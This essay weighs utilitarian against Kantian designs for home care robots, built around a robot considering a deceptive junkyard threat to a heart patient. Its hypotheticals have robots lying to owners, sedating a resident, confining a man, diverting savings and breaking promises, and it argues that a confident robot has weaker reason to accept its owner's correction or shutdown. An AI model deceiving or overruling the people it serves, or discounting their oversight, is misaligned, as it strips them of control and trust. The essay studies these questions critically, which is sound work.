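# Kantian and utilitarian designs for personal service robots, and whether people would accept the morally best one

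## What the two designs are and what it means for people to accept them

A personal service robot does tasks for individual people in a home, care setting or workplace. Sometimes it faces a moral conflict, such as when the person it serves asks for something that will harm them or refuses something that would do them good. Its designers have to give it some way of choosing, and moral philosophy offers two long-established starting points. In utilitarianism, the theory of Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill, the right act is the one that produces the most well-being. In Immanuel Kant's ethics, some acts are duties and others are wrong, regardless of their results.

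A utilitarian design makes the robot choose the action with the highest expected total well-being for everyone affected. A deontological design makes it follow rules or duties that require or forbid some actions regardless of their results. A Kantian design is a deontological design whose duties come from Kant's tests. Philosophers argue over which design is morally better, but whether people would want the better one in their homes and whether any company would make it are questions of fact.

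### Robots now in homes and workplaces

ISO (2021), the international standards organisation, defines a service robot as one that performs useful tasks for people or equipment, in personal or professional use. Its examples of personal tasks include serving items, cleaning, grooming, physical support and giving information. The definition excludes factory arms and medical robots.

Most of the robots that people own do housework. Consumers bought almost 34.2 million robots in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), which counts sales by 238 suppliers and doesn't estimate the industry total. In 2024, robots for domestic tasks made up 97% of consumer robots, and only 536 robots for care at home were sold, according to the federation's *Executive Summary World Robotics 2025* (2025). Almost 250,000 professional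 service robots went to workplaces in 2025. Nearly half of those moved goods, and the next largest group, hospitality robots, mostly guide visitors, give out information or let an absent person appear on a screen.

A care robot may have to choose between honesty and somebody's health, a choice a robot vacuum cleaner seldom faces. ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026) describes a university laboratory's trial of a wheeled care robot, Stretch 4, with a disabled couple in Durham, New Hampshire. Several times a day, the robot rolls into the living room to prompt Brian Marquis, who has a brain injury and dementia, to eat, drink or exercise. It asks him whether he wants to exercise now, yes or no. During the reporter's visit, he said yes, stood up and followed a video on the robot's screen.

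Some robots leave moral choices to a person. The Wall Street Journal spent a day testing NEO, a home humanoid from the company 1X, in October 2025. According to SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real*, a human operator in a virtual-reality headset controlled every task during the test. A robot controlled this way needs no ethical design of its own, because the operator can decide, but the need for one grows as the robot does more by itself.

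### Mr Smith and the junkyard

The harder case is when the patient refuses. Wächter and Lindner (2018), in *An Explorative Comparison of Blame Attributions to Companion Robots*, presented this case to participants as a story. Mr Smith, an elderly man with a weak heart, has a household robot, Jonas, whose job is to get him to exercise more and eat healthier food. Mr Smith is very hard to motivate. Jonas must decide whether to tell him, falsely, that it will be sent to the junkyard if he does not improve. The lie would misuse his trust, but if he believed it, he would do his daily exercise and eat better.

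Wächter and Lindner adapted the story from one that Lindner, Wächter and Bentzen had used in *Discussions About Lying With An Ethical Reasoning Robot*. The thirty students who heard the new version split almost evenly over what Jonas should do. The story omits how likely Mr Smith is to believe the lie or to find it out later. It also omits whether Jonas has run out of honest methods, although the similar robot in the paper's introduction has already tried several.

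The lie would be paternalism, which means overriding a person's choice for that person's own good. Jonas would not force Mr Smith to do anything, but would get round his refusal by giving him a false reason. *Ethical Considerations in Artificial Intelligence Courses* (2017) collects several similar conflicts in care from the film *Robot and Frank*, about a jewel thief and his caretaker robot. If an old man wants to walk about the house despite the risk of a fall, should the robot prevent it? If he asks for help in preparing to end his life, must the robot tell his family?

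### What a utilitarian robot would work out

Jonas needs three ideas from the theory. The first is that the good is happiness or well-being. This is the utilitarian view, and consequentialists, the wider family of thinkers who judge acts by their results, allow that other things may be good as well, as Pettit explains in *Direct Consequentialism Unlimited*. The second is impartiality, which means that a unit of well-being counts the same whoever has it, so the robot's owner gets no extra weight over a neighbour or a nurse. The third is maximising, which means that an act that does some good is still wrong if a better one was available.

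Since a robot cannot know the future, it has to work with probabilities. For each action *a* it would calculate

V(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × [*w*₁(*o*) + *w*₂(*o*) + … + *w*ₙ(*o*)]

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes *o*, P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of an outcome given the action, and *w*₁ to *w*ₙ are the levels of well-being of the *n* people affected. The robot then does whatever has the highest V. Using probabilities here fits how most consequentialists think about blame. It would be odd to call someone wrong for saving a baby because of later events that nobody could have foreseen, and on the view in *Consequentialism* (2020) the right act is the one that tends to do most good as far as the agent can see.

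As an invented example, suppose better habits would add 10 units to Mr Smith's well-being, worrying about Jonas would subtract 2, and there is a 0.8 chance that he believes the lie. The lie then has an expected gain of 0.8 × (10 − 2) = 6.4 units over staying silent. Now suppose that finding out would lower his well-being by 20 units, because he would stop trusting anything Jonas told him. The lie is still better than silence if the chance of discovery is below 0.32. Above that, Jonas should keep quiet. If an honest approach has a higher expected gain than the lie, Jonas should take that instead.

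The utilitarian calculation gives no weight to the lie itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about promises: under classic utilitarianism, breaking one is wrong only because of its future effects on people. Wächter and Lindner take the utilitarian choice to be the lie, because it improves Mr Smith's health while honesty brings no benefit. That is a fair reading of the story as they told it, but it counts no harm from the lie being discovered. A utilitarian who thought discovery likely could choose honesty instead.

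### What a Kantian robot would check

Kant's tests apply to maxims, the principles behind acts. A maxim includes what someone does, in what circumstances and for what purpose. Jonas's might be "When a patient refuses to look after himself, I will tell him something false so that he does." Kant expressed the moral law in several ways, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy* has sections on four of them. Two bear most directly on a robot's choices.

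To apply the universal law test, one imagines a world in which everybody acts on the maxim as if by a law of nature. If the maxim defeats itself in that world, acting on it is wrong. Kant's example is borrowing money on a promise one does not mean to keep. If everyone did this, nobody would believe such promises, so nobody could get a loan by making one. Jonas's maxim looks vulnerable in the same way. If every carer invented threats whenever a patient refused, patients would stop believing carers who reported threats, and the lie would no longer work.

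Some maxims pass that stage and fail a later one. We can imagine a world in which nobody helps anybody, but Kant thought that no rational being could want to live by such a law, since everyone sometimes needs help. Failure at the earlier stage gives a perfect duty, such as the duty not to make lying promises, which allows no exceptions to suit one's wishes. Failure at the later stage gives an imperfect duty, such as the duty to help others, which leaves some choice about whom to help, when and how much.

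Kant's humanity formula requires us to treat persons always also as ends and never merely as means. People harmlessly use one another as means whenever they buy bread or take a taxi. It is wrong, however, to use someone in a way that bypasses his capacity to decide. Mr Smith cannot agree to the lie, because it works only while he does not know about it. His case is less obvious than that of the borrower in Kant's example, who lies for his own benefit, because this lie serves Mr Smith's purposes, or at least his heart. Even so, the Kantian answer seems to be that Jonas may not lie. Jonas still has a duty to help Mr Smith, but it is an imperfect duty, and he has to meet it by honest means.

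Much of Kant's ethics concerns motive, and a design can leave most of that aside. Achieving the Dream's *Kantian Ethics (Main Concepts)* explains that Kant especially esteemed acts done out of duty and approved less of acts that merely accord with it. To decide whether to tell the lie, Jonas needs to know only which choice accords with duty.

### A standard of rightness and a procedure

A utilitarian need not want a robot that calculates the sum, or a Kantian one that applies the tests. A moral theory can serve as a standard of rightness, which settles what makes an act right, or as a decision procedure, a method for choosing acts from day to day. Most consequentialists treat their theory primarily as a standard. The philosopher Brad Hooker, in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, argues that they should prescribe a decision procedure in which rules dominate.

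The gap between a moral standard and a robot's design matters for a product because a manufacturer with a utilitarian standard could build a robot with a deontological design. Suppose she cares only about total well-being. She may doubt that her robots can estimate the chance that an old man sees through a lie. She may also expect that once newspapers report a few such lies, thousands of owners will ignore their robots' medical reminders. For those reasons, she could build a flat ban on lying into every machine.

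There is a similar gap between Kant's theory and a program based on it. Philosophy Talk's *Kant on Lying to Robots, Part II* reports that when its author treated the theory as a formula for what is right or wrong to do, the Kant scholars Allen Wood and Eric Wilson objected that this misread Kant. If they are right, a program that runs the universal law test on one maxim after another uses the theory in a way Kant did not intend. It might still be a good program, but its failures would not automatically count against Kant, just as a bad forecast by Jonas would not refute Mill.

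### Why "deontological" does not mean "Kantian"

The manufacturer's robot never lies, but its rule against lying doesn't come from Kant's ethics. Similarly, many researchers who compare "utilitarian" with "deontological" robots in experiments test rules in general rather than Kant's ethics. Wächter and Lindner explicitly define deontology as any theory on which an act is permissible when it accords with given rules or duties. They note that a formal version of Kantian ethics exists, but they don't use it.

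Because the definition is so broad, the verdict on Mr Smith depends on which rules one picks. Wächter and Lindner give their deontological robot a code that includes "do not lie", which they think is most familiar to their participants, so it tells the truth. They also describe another code, assembled to attract as little blame as possible. Its rule for the Smith case is to care for people's health, so a robot following it would lie. That robot would be just as deontological by their definition, but a Kantian would reject its rule. The British philosopher W. D. Ross proposed another non-Kantian kind of rule, the prima facie duty, which holds unless a weightier duty conflicts with it. A robot with prima facie duties of honesty and of care could lie to Mr Smith whenever care weighed more.

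People in a study who prefer the rule-following robot may like its honesty, its predictability or its obedience to whoever gave the orders, none of which is the same as agreeing with Kant. Work that tests his theory by name is a better guide, though still an indirect one. In *Toward Ethical Robotic Behavior in Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, Chen, Surendran and colleagues (2022) had ethics experts apply Kantian ethics, utilitarianism, virtue ethics and the ethics of care to a robot that sorts pills with an older adult and one that plays a game with a child. Their survey shows what experts think Kant's theory implies for a robot, but an owner might see it quite differently. The field also extends beyond Kantian and utilitarian theories. Van Wynsberghe evaluates service robots using the ethics of care, which starts from relationships, roles and responsibilities, and which she classes as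 neither consequentialist nor deontological.

### Moral acceptability and acceptance

A design is morally acceptable if it is right, or at least permissible, for a robot to decide in that way. Only ethical argument can show that. Acceptance is a matter of what people do and think: whether they in fact approve of a design, buy it, keep using it or agree to build it. A robot that flattered its owner into overspending might sell very well and be wrong. One that would never tell a comforting lie might be right and go back to the shop within a week. (Whether people's dislike of a design is itself a moral reason against it is a separate dispute.)

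Researchers do not always say which kind of acceptance they have measured. Wächter and Lindner asked students how much blame a robot deserved, and used the answers to draw a conclusion about how to make robots act in ways that humans accept. Low blame is a form of approval, but the students had only one conversation with a talking robotic head in a laboratory, and none of them lived with Jonas.

Whether people approve of a robot beforehand can also be a poor predictor of whether they will use it. The New Hampshire laboratory asked older adults in memory care what sort of robot they would like at home. Many preferred something like a pet, and people often said that Stretch looked like a coat hanger. The laboratory's director, Momotaz Begum, told ABC News that her team learned over time that the robot's look did not matter.

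Buying seems a stricter test because it costs money, though sometimes very little. 1X (2026) announced that NEO's first year of production, more than 10,000 robots, had sold out within five days of its launch in October 2025. No customer had one yet, and SlashGear notes that a refundable $200 deposit was enough to reserve the $20,000 machine. The figure is good evidence that thousands of people like the idea of a household robot, but it gives no evidence of how they would want NEO to treat someone like Mr Smith.

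The closest available evidence on continued use comes from the maker of ElliQ, a talking tabletop robot for older people. Intuition Robotics' *ElliQ, the AI Smart Care Device, to Help Washington Medicaid Recipients* (2026) reports an average of 60 interactions a day in a pilot programme in Washington State. This suggests people can tolerate a robot that starts conversations and reminds them to take their pills. However, the report covers current participants, so it would miss anyone who had already stopped using the robot, and accepting reminders is very different from accepting deception.

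Companies decide whether to build these robots, and their reasons may differ from their customers'. Aaron Edsinger, chief executive of Hello Robot, which makes Stretch, defends the robot's plain looks by arguing that a humanoid would set expectations too high. A company deciding whether its robot may lie to a heart patient would also have to consider expectations, as well as who is responsible for the lie if the patient is harmed.

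## The case for and against a utilitarian robot in the home

A company might worry about having to answer for Jonas's lie and still think that the best robot to build is one that reliably does the most good. In *There is no ‘I’ in ‘Robot’* (2009), the philosopher Christopher Grau asks whether we should program a robot to be an accurate and effective utilitarian if we could. He concludes that the robot should not treat human beings in a utilitarian way, though he thinks one of the best-known objections to utilitarianism has little force against a machine.

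### Why programmers like utilitarianism

Grau starts from the 2004 film *I, Robot*, in which robots obey Isaac Asimov's law that a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. The central computer, VIKI, reinterprets the law as protecting humanity as a whole, and its robots restrain people to stop them destroying themselves. Nothing in the film suggests that VIKI's forecast is wrong or that its robots use more force than they need. The audience is still supposed to side with Del Spooner, the hero who fights them.

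Grau sees why utilitarianism attracts people who build machines. It puts all of morality under one principle, which sounds like common sense because few people would knowingly choose the act that relieves less suffering. It also seems to supply a method that suits programmers, since Bentham's "hedonic calculus" for measuring pleasures and pains turns questions of right and wrong into arithmetic.

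In *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2019) adds that because we build machines to bring about results, we should prefer the ones that bring about results we want. He sees little sense in having machines follow moral rules when the results would be very bad for humanity, as long as the machines show no sign of self-awareness. Della Foresta (2020), in *Consequentialism and Machine Ethics*, likewise argues that consequentialism is the most plausible basis for a machine's ethics.

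Russell also takes from the economist John Harsanyi an argument for adding people's well-being together. It concerns an agent that acts for a whole population and is indifferent between two outcomes whenever everyone in the population is. Harsanyi proved that, given standard assumptions about rational choice and provided everyone starts with the same beliefs about the world, such an agent must maximise a weighted sum of everyone's utilities. He also argued that an impersonal agent should weight everyone equally, but the theorem does not require this. It therefore allows a household robot to give more weight to the person who paid for it.

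### The doctor and the five patients

Grau's first worry is that utilitarianism conflicts with deep intuitions about justice and individual rights. A doctor could kill one healthy but lonely and unhappy man and use his organs to save five patients, who together would have more happiness than he ever could. If killing him produces the most happiness, utilitarianism seems to endorse it.

A household robot is unlikely to harvest organs, but it could face smaller cases of the same kind. For example, a robot might be on night duty in a care home where a woman's shouting keeps five neighbours awake. The robot could slip her a sedative. If she would lose 10 units of well-being and each neighbour would gain 3, sedating her would raise total well-being by 5 units.

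Russell answers the organ case by arguing that such a policy would make life intolerably insecure for everyone, so a utilitarian wouldn't consider it. Critics usually reply by supposing that the doctor acts once and nobody ever finds out. This is harder to suppose about a robot. If the same software runs in thousands of machines, a choice in one care home is in effect a policy for all of them, and somebody may well read the logs. Russell's reply therefore works better for robots than for doctors, but it protects the woman only through other people's fear. If that fear came to 4 units, the neighbours' gain of 15 would still exceed the total loss of 14, and she would get the sedative.

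Grau uses an argument from John Rawls to explain what has gone wrong. One person can sensibly accept pain now for a larger benefit later. Utilitarianism applies that reasoning to a whole society, as if its members were a single person, but the woman who takes the drug is not one of the people who sleep better. Grau thinks the violation is the same whether a human or a robot commits it, so redesigning the robot's mind could not remove the objection.

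### One thought too many

Spooner has a personal grudge against robots because one of them saved him instead of a little girl. It had a 45% chance of saving him and an 11% chance of saving her. He says that 11% was more than enough. Grau considers whether Spooner might think the robot miscalculated, since the girl had longer to live and perhaps more people who would miss her. At those odds, saving her would have had to be worth just over four times as much as saving him to justify choosing her. But Grau thinks Spooner more likely objects to the robot calculating at all.

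The philosopher Bernard Williams made a similar complaint about human utilitarians. In his example, a man can save either his wife or a stranger. A utilitarian may be able to justify saving the wife, but Williams thinks a man who needs that justification has "one thought too many". His wife might have hoped he would save her just because she was his wife. Grau doesn't think utilitarians can escape this complaint by saying that nobody has to calculate on the spot, because the complaint is about what justifies the man's choice.

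Wolf (1982), in *Moral Saints*, extends the worry from a single choice to a whole life. A moral saint, whose every action is as good as possible, would spend all her time helping the sick and hungry and would never read Victorian novels or play the oboe. A utilitarian could practise the oboe a little if it made her better at good works, but she would have to be willing to stop as soon as it no longer served the general good. Wolf finds this a weak and peculiar way to love music. She suspects that a Kantian who valued everything out of respect for the moral law would also have one thought too many, so the integrity objection does not by itself favour a Kantian design.

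The best-known utilitarian reply is Peter Railton's *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* (1984). His example is Juan, who does things for his wife, Linda, because he loves her and not because he has worked out the general good. But Juan would live differently if he came to think his way of life morally indefensible. Railton calls such a person a sophisticated consequentialist, meaning someone committed to living in the way that does most good but not to any particular way of thinking. *The Alienation Objection*, a chapter on the website Utilitarianism.net, describes another reply, that a utilitarian's concern for the general good can include direct concern for particular people. Cocking and Oakley (1995) object that Railton misidentifies the problem. They argue that the conditions under which people would continue a relationship help determine what kind of relationship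 it is, so Juan's willingness to live differently on moral grounds is a problem even if he never thinks about it.

Whoever is right about Juan, Grau doubts that the objection carries much weight against a robot. Its makers largely decide whether it has projects and attachments that could conflict with impartial morality, and they can leave them out. Jonas, for instance, does not have to give up an oboe. The case would be different if a robot had what Grau calls an "existential" self, one that can wonder whether its life is meaningful. He thinks it may be wrong to create such a robot and then make it subordinate everything to the general good, so we may have a duty to build simpler ones. Russell similarly argues that we will certainly require robots to sacrifice themselves to save others, though we do not expect this of ordinary people.

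Grau's answer addresses the damage to the one who acts but leaves out the wife, who in Williams's example hoped for something better. Mr Smith might feel hurt to learn that Jonas brings his slippers only because no other use of the next two minutes scored higher. Or he might not care, since he never supposed Jonas was fond of him.

### How robots should treat one another

Rawls's objection assumes that the people affected are separate individuals, and Grau doubts that most robots would be. If a robot were psychologically very similar to us, it would have an individual identity, and nobody should sacrifice it for a greater total good. A robot that could feel but had no such identity would be in roughly the same position as many animals. Grau thinks something close to utilitarianism is appropriate for how we treat most animals, though he has doubts about applying it to great apes and about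 inflicting great suffering on one animal to spare many others a little.

He therefore concludes that designers should program sentient robots without individual identities to treat each other by utilitarian principles, and that humans should treat them the same way. For robots that feel nothing, a more general consequentialist theory would do. Developing a utilitarian robot may be reasonable for these purposes, even though it should not treat humans as a utilitarian would or advise them on how to treat one another. In a home, for example, a care robot may crush the vacuum cleaner if that is the only way to reach a man who has fallen. This does not wrong the vacuum cleaner, but it could wrong its owner, who is a person.

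A utilitarian can reject Grau's conclusion about humans, because it relies on intuitions about rights that she may think are mistaken. She will find it harder to dismiss the problems that come with ownership, because they could prevent the good results she wants from the robot.

### Whether it would stay with its owner

Russell imagines Harriet coming home hungry after missing lunch and asking her robot, Robbie, to make dinner. Robbie tells her that people in Somalia need help more urgently, that it is leaving now, and that she should cook for herself. Nobody would buy such a robot, so nobody would build one, and people in Somalia would be no better off. Russell calls this the Somalia problem. Robbie has applied utilitarian impartiality correctly, but it is serving a private household. As Russell notes, Bentham and Harsanyi offered their principles as a guide to public decisions, and Harsanyi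 did not expect individuals to be so selfless.

A utilitarian can say that Robbie has the facts wrong. Railton argues that where a proper system of disaster relief exists, people who drop everything to help will probably get in the way. So would ten thousand kitchen robots arriving in Somalia at once, and Russell expects robots to coordinate so that they don't all go. But that reply doesn't help Mr Smith if the woman next door is sicker than he is and Jonas could do more good there.

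Money raises the same difficulty. In another of Railton's examples, Juan and Linda have a commuting marriage and normally meet every other week, but Juan makes an extra trip because she seems low. The fare could have helped Oxfam dig a well in a drought-stricken village. Railton supposes that the well would have done more good, so the trip was the wrong act. Yet Juan may be right to have the character that led him to make it, because if he were less devoted, he might become cynical and self-centred and do less good over his life.

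That defence of loyalty depends on human psychology. Jonas will not turn cynical. A robot that pays Harriet's bills could send her holiday savings to the village and be just as attentive the next morning. It should hold back because she would cut off its access to her account, and other owners would do the same. This is a good reason not to empty the account, but a much weaker reason not to divert two dollars a week that she never misses.

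Russell suggests giving Robbie some loyalty to Harriet, perhaps in proportion to what she paid. In the notation used earlier for well-being, Robbie would maximise the expected value of

λ × *w*(Harriet) + the sum of everyone else's *w*

where λ is greater than 1. Suppose that an evening of Robbie's work is worth 1 unit to Harriet and 50 units to strangers. Robbie stays home only if λ is above 50. But if λ is 60, Robbie would also take something worth 59 units from a stranger in order to give Harriet 1, unless the wider effects of theft outweighed the gain. Robin Hanson, in his review *Russell’s Human Compatible*, makes the general point that any extra weight on Harriet could lead Robbie to steal or jump queues for her. He expects other people's robots to watch for this and discourage it, so that smart robots would cheat no more than smart human servants do. His answer assumes that most people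 have such robots, which would not be true in the early years.

Most people would want a robot that favours its owner when helping but never robs anyone for her, and no single value of λ gives this behaviour. It can come from rule utilitarianism, which holds that an act is right if it conforms to the rules whose general acceptance would do the most good. Those rules could plausibly let a robot serve its own household first, forbid it to take from anyone (its owner included), and require it to stop for a passer-by who is having a heart attack. Russell's purely loyal robot would keep walking so that Harriet's ice cream didn't melt. *MoralityGym* (2026), a benchmark for the moral choices of AI agents, classes preference for particular individuals as a deontological element, and a robot with these rules would have a deontological design, like the utilitarian manufacturer's robot that never lies.

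Railton rejects rule utilitarianism because following the best rules could be disastrous in a world where other people do not accept them. That is less of a worry for a manufacturer who can install the same rules in every robot, although she cannot make the owners accept them. A robot that follows such rules therefore mostly avoids the partiality problem, which remains serious for one that adds up the effects of each act.

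### When it would overrule its owner

Grau says little about paternalism, but he suggests that it offends people in large part because paternalists often don't have their subjects' best interests in mind. A well-informed and benevolent robot would avoid that objection, but its owner might still feel that the decision had been his to make.

Russell thinks critics underestimate what a utilitarian robot would take into account. If Harriet wants to climb Everest, a crude Robbie might carry her to the top. A properly designed one would understand that she wants the challenge, would check her equipment and training, and might have to accept her right to run an appreciable risk of death. Russell follows Harsanyi's view that what is good for a person ultimately depends on that person's own wants. This rules out a robot that imposes its maker's idea of a healthy life. But Harsanyi also allowed that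 people have short-term desires that contradict their "deeper preferences". Mr Smith may want to sit in his chair today but have a deeper preference to be alive next year. A robot that serves the deeper preference can overrule him and describe this as giving him what he wants.

A utilitarian can also count autonomy as good in itself, as Railton does when he includes it among several such goods, each with a weight. Suppose the old man wants to walk about the house despite the risk of a fall, which would do him 100 units of harm, while confinement would cause him 4 units of frustration. The robot should stop him when the chance of a fall is above 4%. If his autonomy is worth another 6 units, the threshold rises to 10%. It may rise further once the robot allows for long-run effects, because a man who seldom gets his way may stop deciding things for himself or start hiding his plans. Still, if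 a wet floor raises the chance to 20%, the robot may lock the door.

Russell's own safeguard is to make the robot uncertain about what people want. It then has a reason to ask, and to let its owner switch it off, because his objection is evidence that it has made a mistake. This is sensible for a new robot, but the reason to defer weakens as the robot learns. After ten years with the same man, it might predict his preferences better than he can, and his protest would then be weak evidence of a mistake. These replies therefore don't solve the paternalism problem. They make a utilitarian robot interfere less often, but they don't give the owner the final say when the robot is confident and right.

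### Whether its promises would be worth anything

Mr Smith might tell Jonas that he has stopped taking one of his pills, and get the robot to promise not to tell his daughter. A week later, Jonas might estimate that telling her would do slightly more good than keeping quiet. Russell accepts that people's unhappiness at a broken rule is a real consequence, but denies that it has infinite weight. The promise therefore gives Jonas a reason to keep quiet, but other consequences can outweigh it. In effect, Jonas has only predicted that keeping quiet will still seem best a week later.

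A utilitarian would naturally answer that trust is worth a great deal over time. If Mr Smith discovers the breach, he may not mention the next chest pain, and other owners may grow wary too, as the manufacturer who banned lying feared. So a utilitarian robot should keep nearly every promise that somebody can check. But an owner who understands the design can foresee that the robot would break its word when nobody would ever know, and he may confide less in it even if it never does.

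R. M. Hare's two-level theory of moral thinking seems to address this difficulty. At the intuitive level, people follow principles such as not stealing in their daily lives, according to Utilitarianism.net's *Richard Hare*. At the critical level, they set their intuitions aside. Hare thought the logic of moral language then leads to utilitarianism, as Thomas Nagel explains in his London Review of Books review, *Moral Thinking*. A two-level robot would normally keep its promises without calculating, and would calculate when its rules conflicted or did not cover the case.

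McDonough (1992), in *Moral Rules, Utilitarianism and Schizophrenic Moral Education*, objects that everyday rules conflict much more often than Hare supposed, so people would need to use critical thinking very often. The objection is strong in Mr Smith's case. Jonas has one rule to keep promises and another to protect Mr Smith's health, and they conflict over the pill. Jonas would go back to calculating just when Mr Smith needed it to keep its promise.

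The manufacturer could instead do all the critical thinking herself and give Jonas a fixed rule to keep secrets unless somebody's life is in danger. Railton's argument for sturdy habits partly supports this design. He thinks people cannot train themselves to act promptly in exactly those emergencies where speed is best, so they do better with a rough habit that sometimes misfires. A robot might manage a much finer rule than a person could, but Mr Smith would not know when it applied. He can understand the rough rule and decide what to tell Jonas accordingly. Under that rule, though, Jonas will sometimes keep quiet when speaking would have done more good.

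The trust problem therefore remains for any robot that is free to recalculate, and the remedy is to remove that freedom. Railton accepts that consequentialists could have reason to go further and become Kantians, for example if a demon punished humanity whenever people failed to use a Kantian morality. Owners who refuse to confide in a calculating robot would give its maker a similar but weaker reason to build a Kantian one.

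## The case for and against a Kantian robot in the home

A Kantian robot would keep its promise about Mr Smith's pill even if telling his daughter would do slightly more good. Mr Smith would therefore know what he was risking when he confided in it, as he could not with a robot that was free to recalculate whether to keep its promise. The design's other attractions also answer complaints about the utilitarian robot.

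### What its owner would gain

A utilitarian robot might lock the door once an old man's chance of falling rose high enough. The decision to walk about his own house is his under the humanity formula, even if the floor is wet. A Kantian robot could warn him, offer an arm or mop up the water, because these help him do what he has decided to do. It would also tell him the truth about the risk, so that the decision was really his.

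The formula also forbids sedating the shouting woman in the care home without her agreement. Doing so would use her merely as a means to her neighbours' sleep, however many of them there are.

McDonald (2022), in *AI, alignment, and the categorical imperative*, extends this protection to people who have agreed to give it up. He imagines a self-driving car whose terms of sale let it lock the driver in unless the driver is about to do whatever benefits the most people. McDonald thinks the driver was wrong to agree to these terms, because they treat the driver's future self merely as a means to the general good. By the same reasoning, a robot's maker could not defend confining Harriet on the grounds that she had agreed to it.

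Respecting people's choices is harder when their ability to choose is in doubt, as it often is for the people care robots serve. Kant thought persons were special because they could govern themselves by moral rules. If a man with dementia heads for an icy street at three in the morning, a Kantian could argue that the robot may stop him because he is too confused to make the kind of choice the formula protects. But the robot would then have to judge how confused he is. McDonald doubts that a machine could recognise persons in the moral sense, or distinguish using someone from merely using him, since both require ethical insight as well as facts.

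### A proposal for social robots

In *Programmed to do good*, Fink, Maresch and Gartner (2023) argue that designers should base the algorithms of social robots on the categorical imperative, Kant's name for the basic moral law. They count care robots and self-driving cars as social robots. They reject Asimov's laws, which do not settle how a robot should distribute harm when it cannot avoid harming someone. They also reject any algorithm that balances good effects against bad ones to maximise utility.

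Part of their case against utility is that it cannot justify rules that restrict a robot. If obeying a rule served a perfectly rational robot's long-term interest, the robot would do what the rule required anyway, and the rule would be pointless. This argument does not work against the utilitarian manufacturer who banned lying, because her robots are not perfectly rational. They may misjudge whether an old man will see through a lie, and she wrote the ban to stop them from acting on that mistake.

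They are more convincing when they criticise programmers who present a robot's choices as dictated by the circumstances. Facts alone don't settle what a robot ought to do, so the programmer has made a choice and owes people a justification. But a utilitarian programmer can accept this and offer her own justification, so the point supports taking responsibility more than it supports Kant.

Fink and colleagues would have the robot simulate each possible action and test whether one would want that action to become a generally valid law, instead of calculating a utilitarian sum. The robot could act only if the result agreed with a consensus reached in public debate. It would learn about that debate from large collections of scientific publications and media releases, and its maxims would differ between communities and change over time.

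This departs from Kant, who thought a lying promise was wrong everywhere. A robot that learned from a town where most nurses tell frail patients comforting lies might conclude that it could lie too. Inferring a duty from a collection of articles also seems to be the step from facts to obligations that the paper criticises. The paper also brings utility back in by allowing communities to consider it when they make their laws.

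The paper acknowledges several gaps. The simulation would need a lot of data and computing power, and the data would have to suit each society. The expense would continue throughout a robot's life, and the paper suggests covering it with a global tax on every robot sold. It also supplies no rules, maxims or laws. Jonas's programmer would learn from it that she must test the robot's maxim, but not how to write the maxim down.

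### Writing down a maxim

Thomas Powers's *Prospects for a Kantian Machine* (2006) considers three accounts of how a machine could apply the categorical imperative. In the first, the machine checks a maxim for consistency and deduces from the facts what it may do. The second adds commonsense reasoning, in which a new fact can overturn an earlier conclusion. The third resembles the way people adjust a belief to fit with the rest of their beliefs. Programmers have since written software that runs some of Kant's tests.

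All three accounts start from a maxim, and its wording can decide the result. A maxim of lying to patients who refuse to look after themselves fails, because if every carer acted on it, patients would stop believing carers. But Jonas's maxim could instead be to tell a man with a weak heart, whose robot is called Jonas, that the robot is going to the junkyard. Hardly anyone could ever act on that maxim, so even if everyone who could did, patients would still trust carers and the lie would still work. A programmer has to stop the robot from passing the test by adding details, but she cannot ban all details, because some of them matter.

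Sanwoolu (2025) encountered the wording problem after asking Google's Gemini to imagine itself as a Kantian and judge Harry, who had baked bread in an inefficient oven. Gemini took Harry's maxim to be using such an oven even though it wastes energy, and rejected it. When asked for other possible maxims, Gemini suggested that Harry used the oven because he couldn't afford a better one, and called this version "trickier". McDonald had doubted in 2022 that neural networks could imagine a world in which everyone acts on the same maxim. Gemini could do this, but it had no settled way of deciding which maxim was Harry's.

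The philosopher Jonathan Dancy raises a related objection, which Sanwoolu tries to answer. Kant's test assesses a maxim once somebody has decided which facts to include in it, and Dancy argues that Kant gives no help with that decision. For example, causing someone pain is wrong, but it may not be wrong if the pain is a legal punishment, and it is wrong again if the court convicted an innocent person.

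Sanwoolu replies that Kant leaves it to practical judgement. Someone who has promised Toby $5,000 starts with the maxim of always keeping promises. She then notices that Toby forced her to make the promise, revises the maxim to account for this, and tests the new version. An AI system has no practical judgement in Kant's sense, but Sanwoolu thinks the transformer, the architecture behind current language models, can do the same job because it picks out which parts of a text matter in context.

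This may well work, but it would make Jonas harder for its owner to predict. The learned judgement would settle much of the moral question before the test began, so Mr Smith could no longer rely on Jonas's rules alone. He would also have to predict how Jonas would describe his case.

### Running the test

Programmers must also decide what counts as failing. *Automated Kantian Ethics* (2022) contrasts two interpretations. Under the logical interpretation, a maxim fails if acting on it would be impossible in a world where everybody did so. Under the practical interpretation, which the Kant scholar Christine Korsgaard favours, it fails if acting on it would be ineffective in that world. Jonas's maxim might pass the logical test, because carers could still tell patients false things even if all carers lied. It would fail the practical test, because patients would no longer believe them.

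Kant seems to have needed extra premises. His argument against suicide out of self-love assumes that the purpose of self-love is to further life. McDonald reports Powers's argument that principles like this hold generally but have exceptions, and that it is unclear how to put them in a form a machine can compute. Even Kant might have allowed someone to give up his life to save people he loved. Many principles that apply in the home also have exceptions. For example, a patient who says no to his exercises usually means it, but perhaps not if he is already laughing and getting out of his chair.

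Powers also points out that the universal law formula, used as a constraint, only identifies what is forbidden. A robot that stood still while a man choked might break no rule. A programmer could partly fix this by also testing the opposite maxim. If "never help a choking man" fails the test, the robot must sometimes help. McDonald prefers the humanity formula, which includes a positive duty to further other people's ends.

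### Whether a Kantian may build one

Ryan Tonkens argues in *A Challenge for Machine Ethics* (2009) that even if engineers solved all these problems, they should not build a Kantian moral agent, because doing so would violate Kant's ethics. White sets out Tonkens's reasoning in *Autonomous Reboot* before replying to it.

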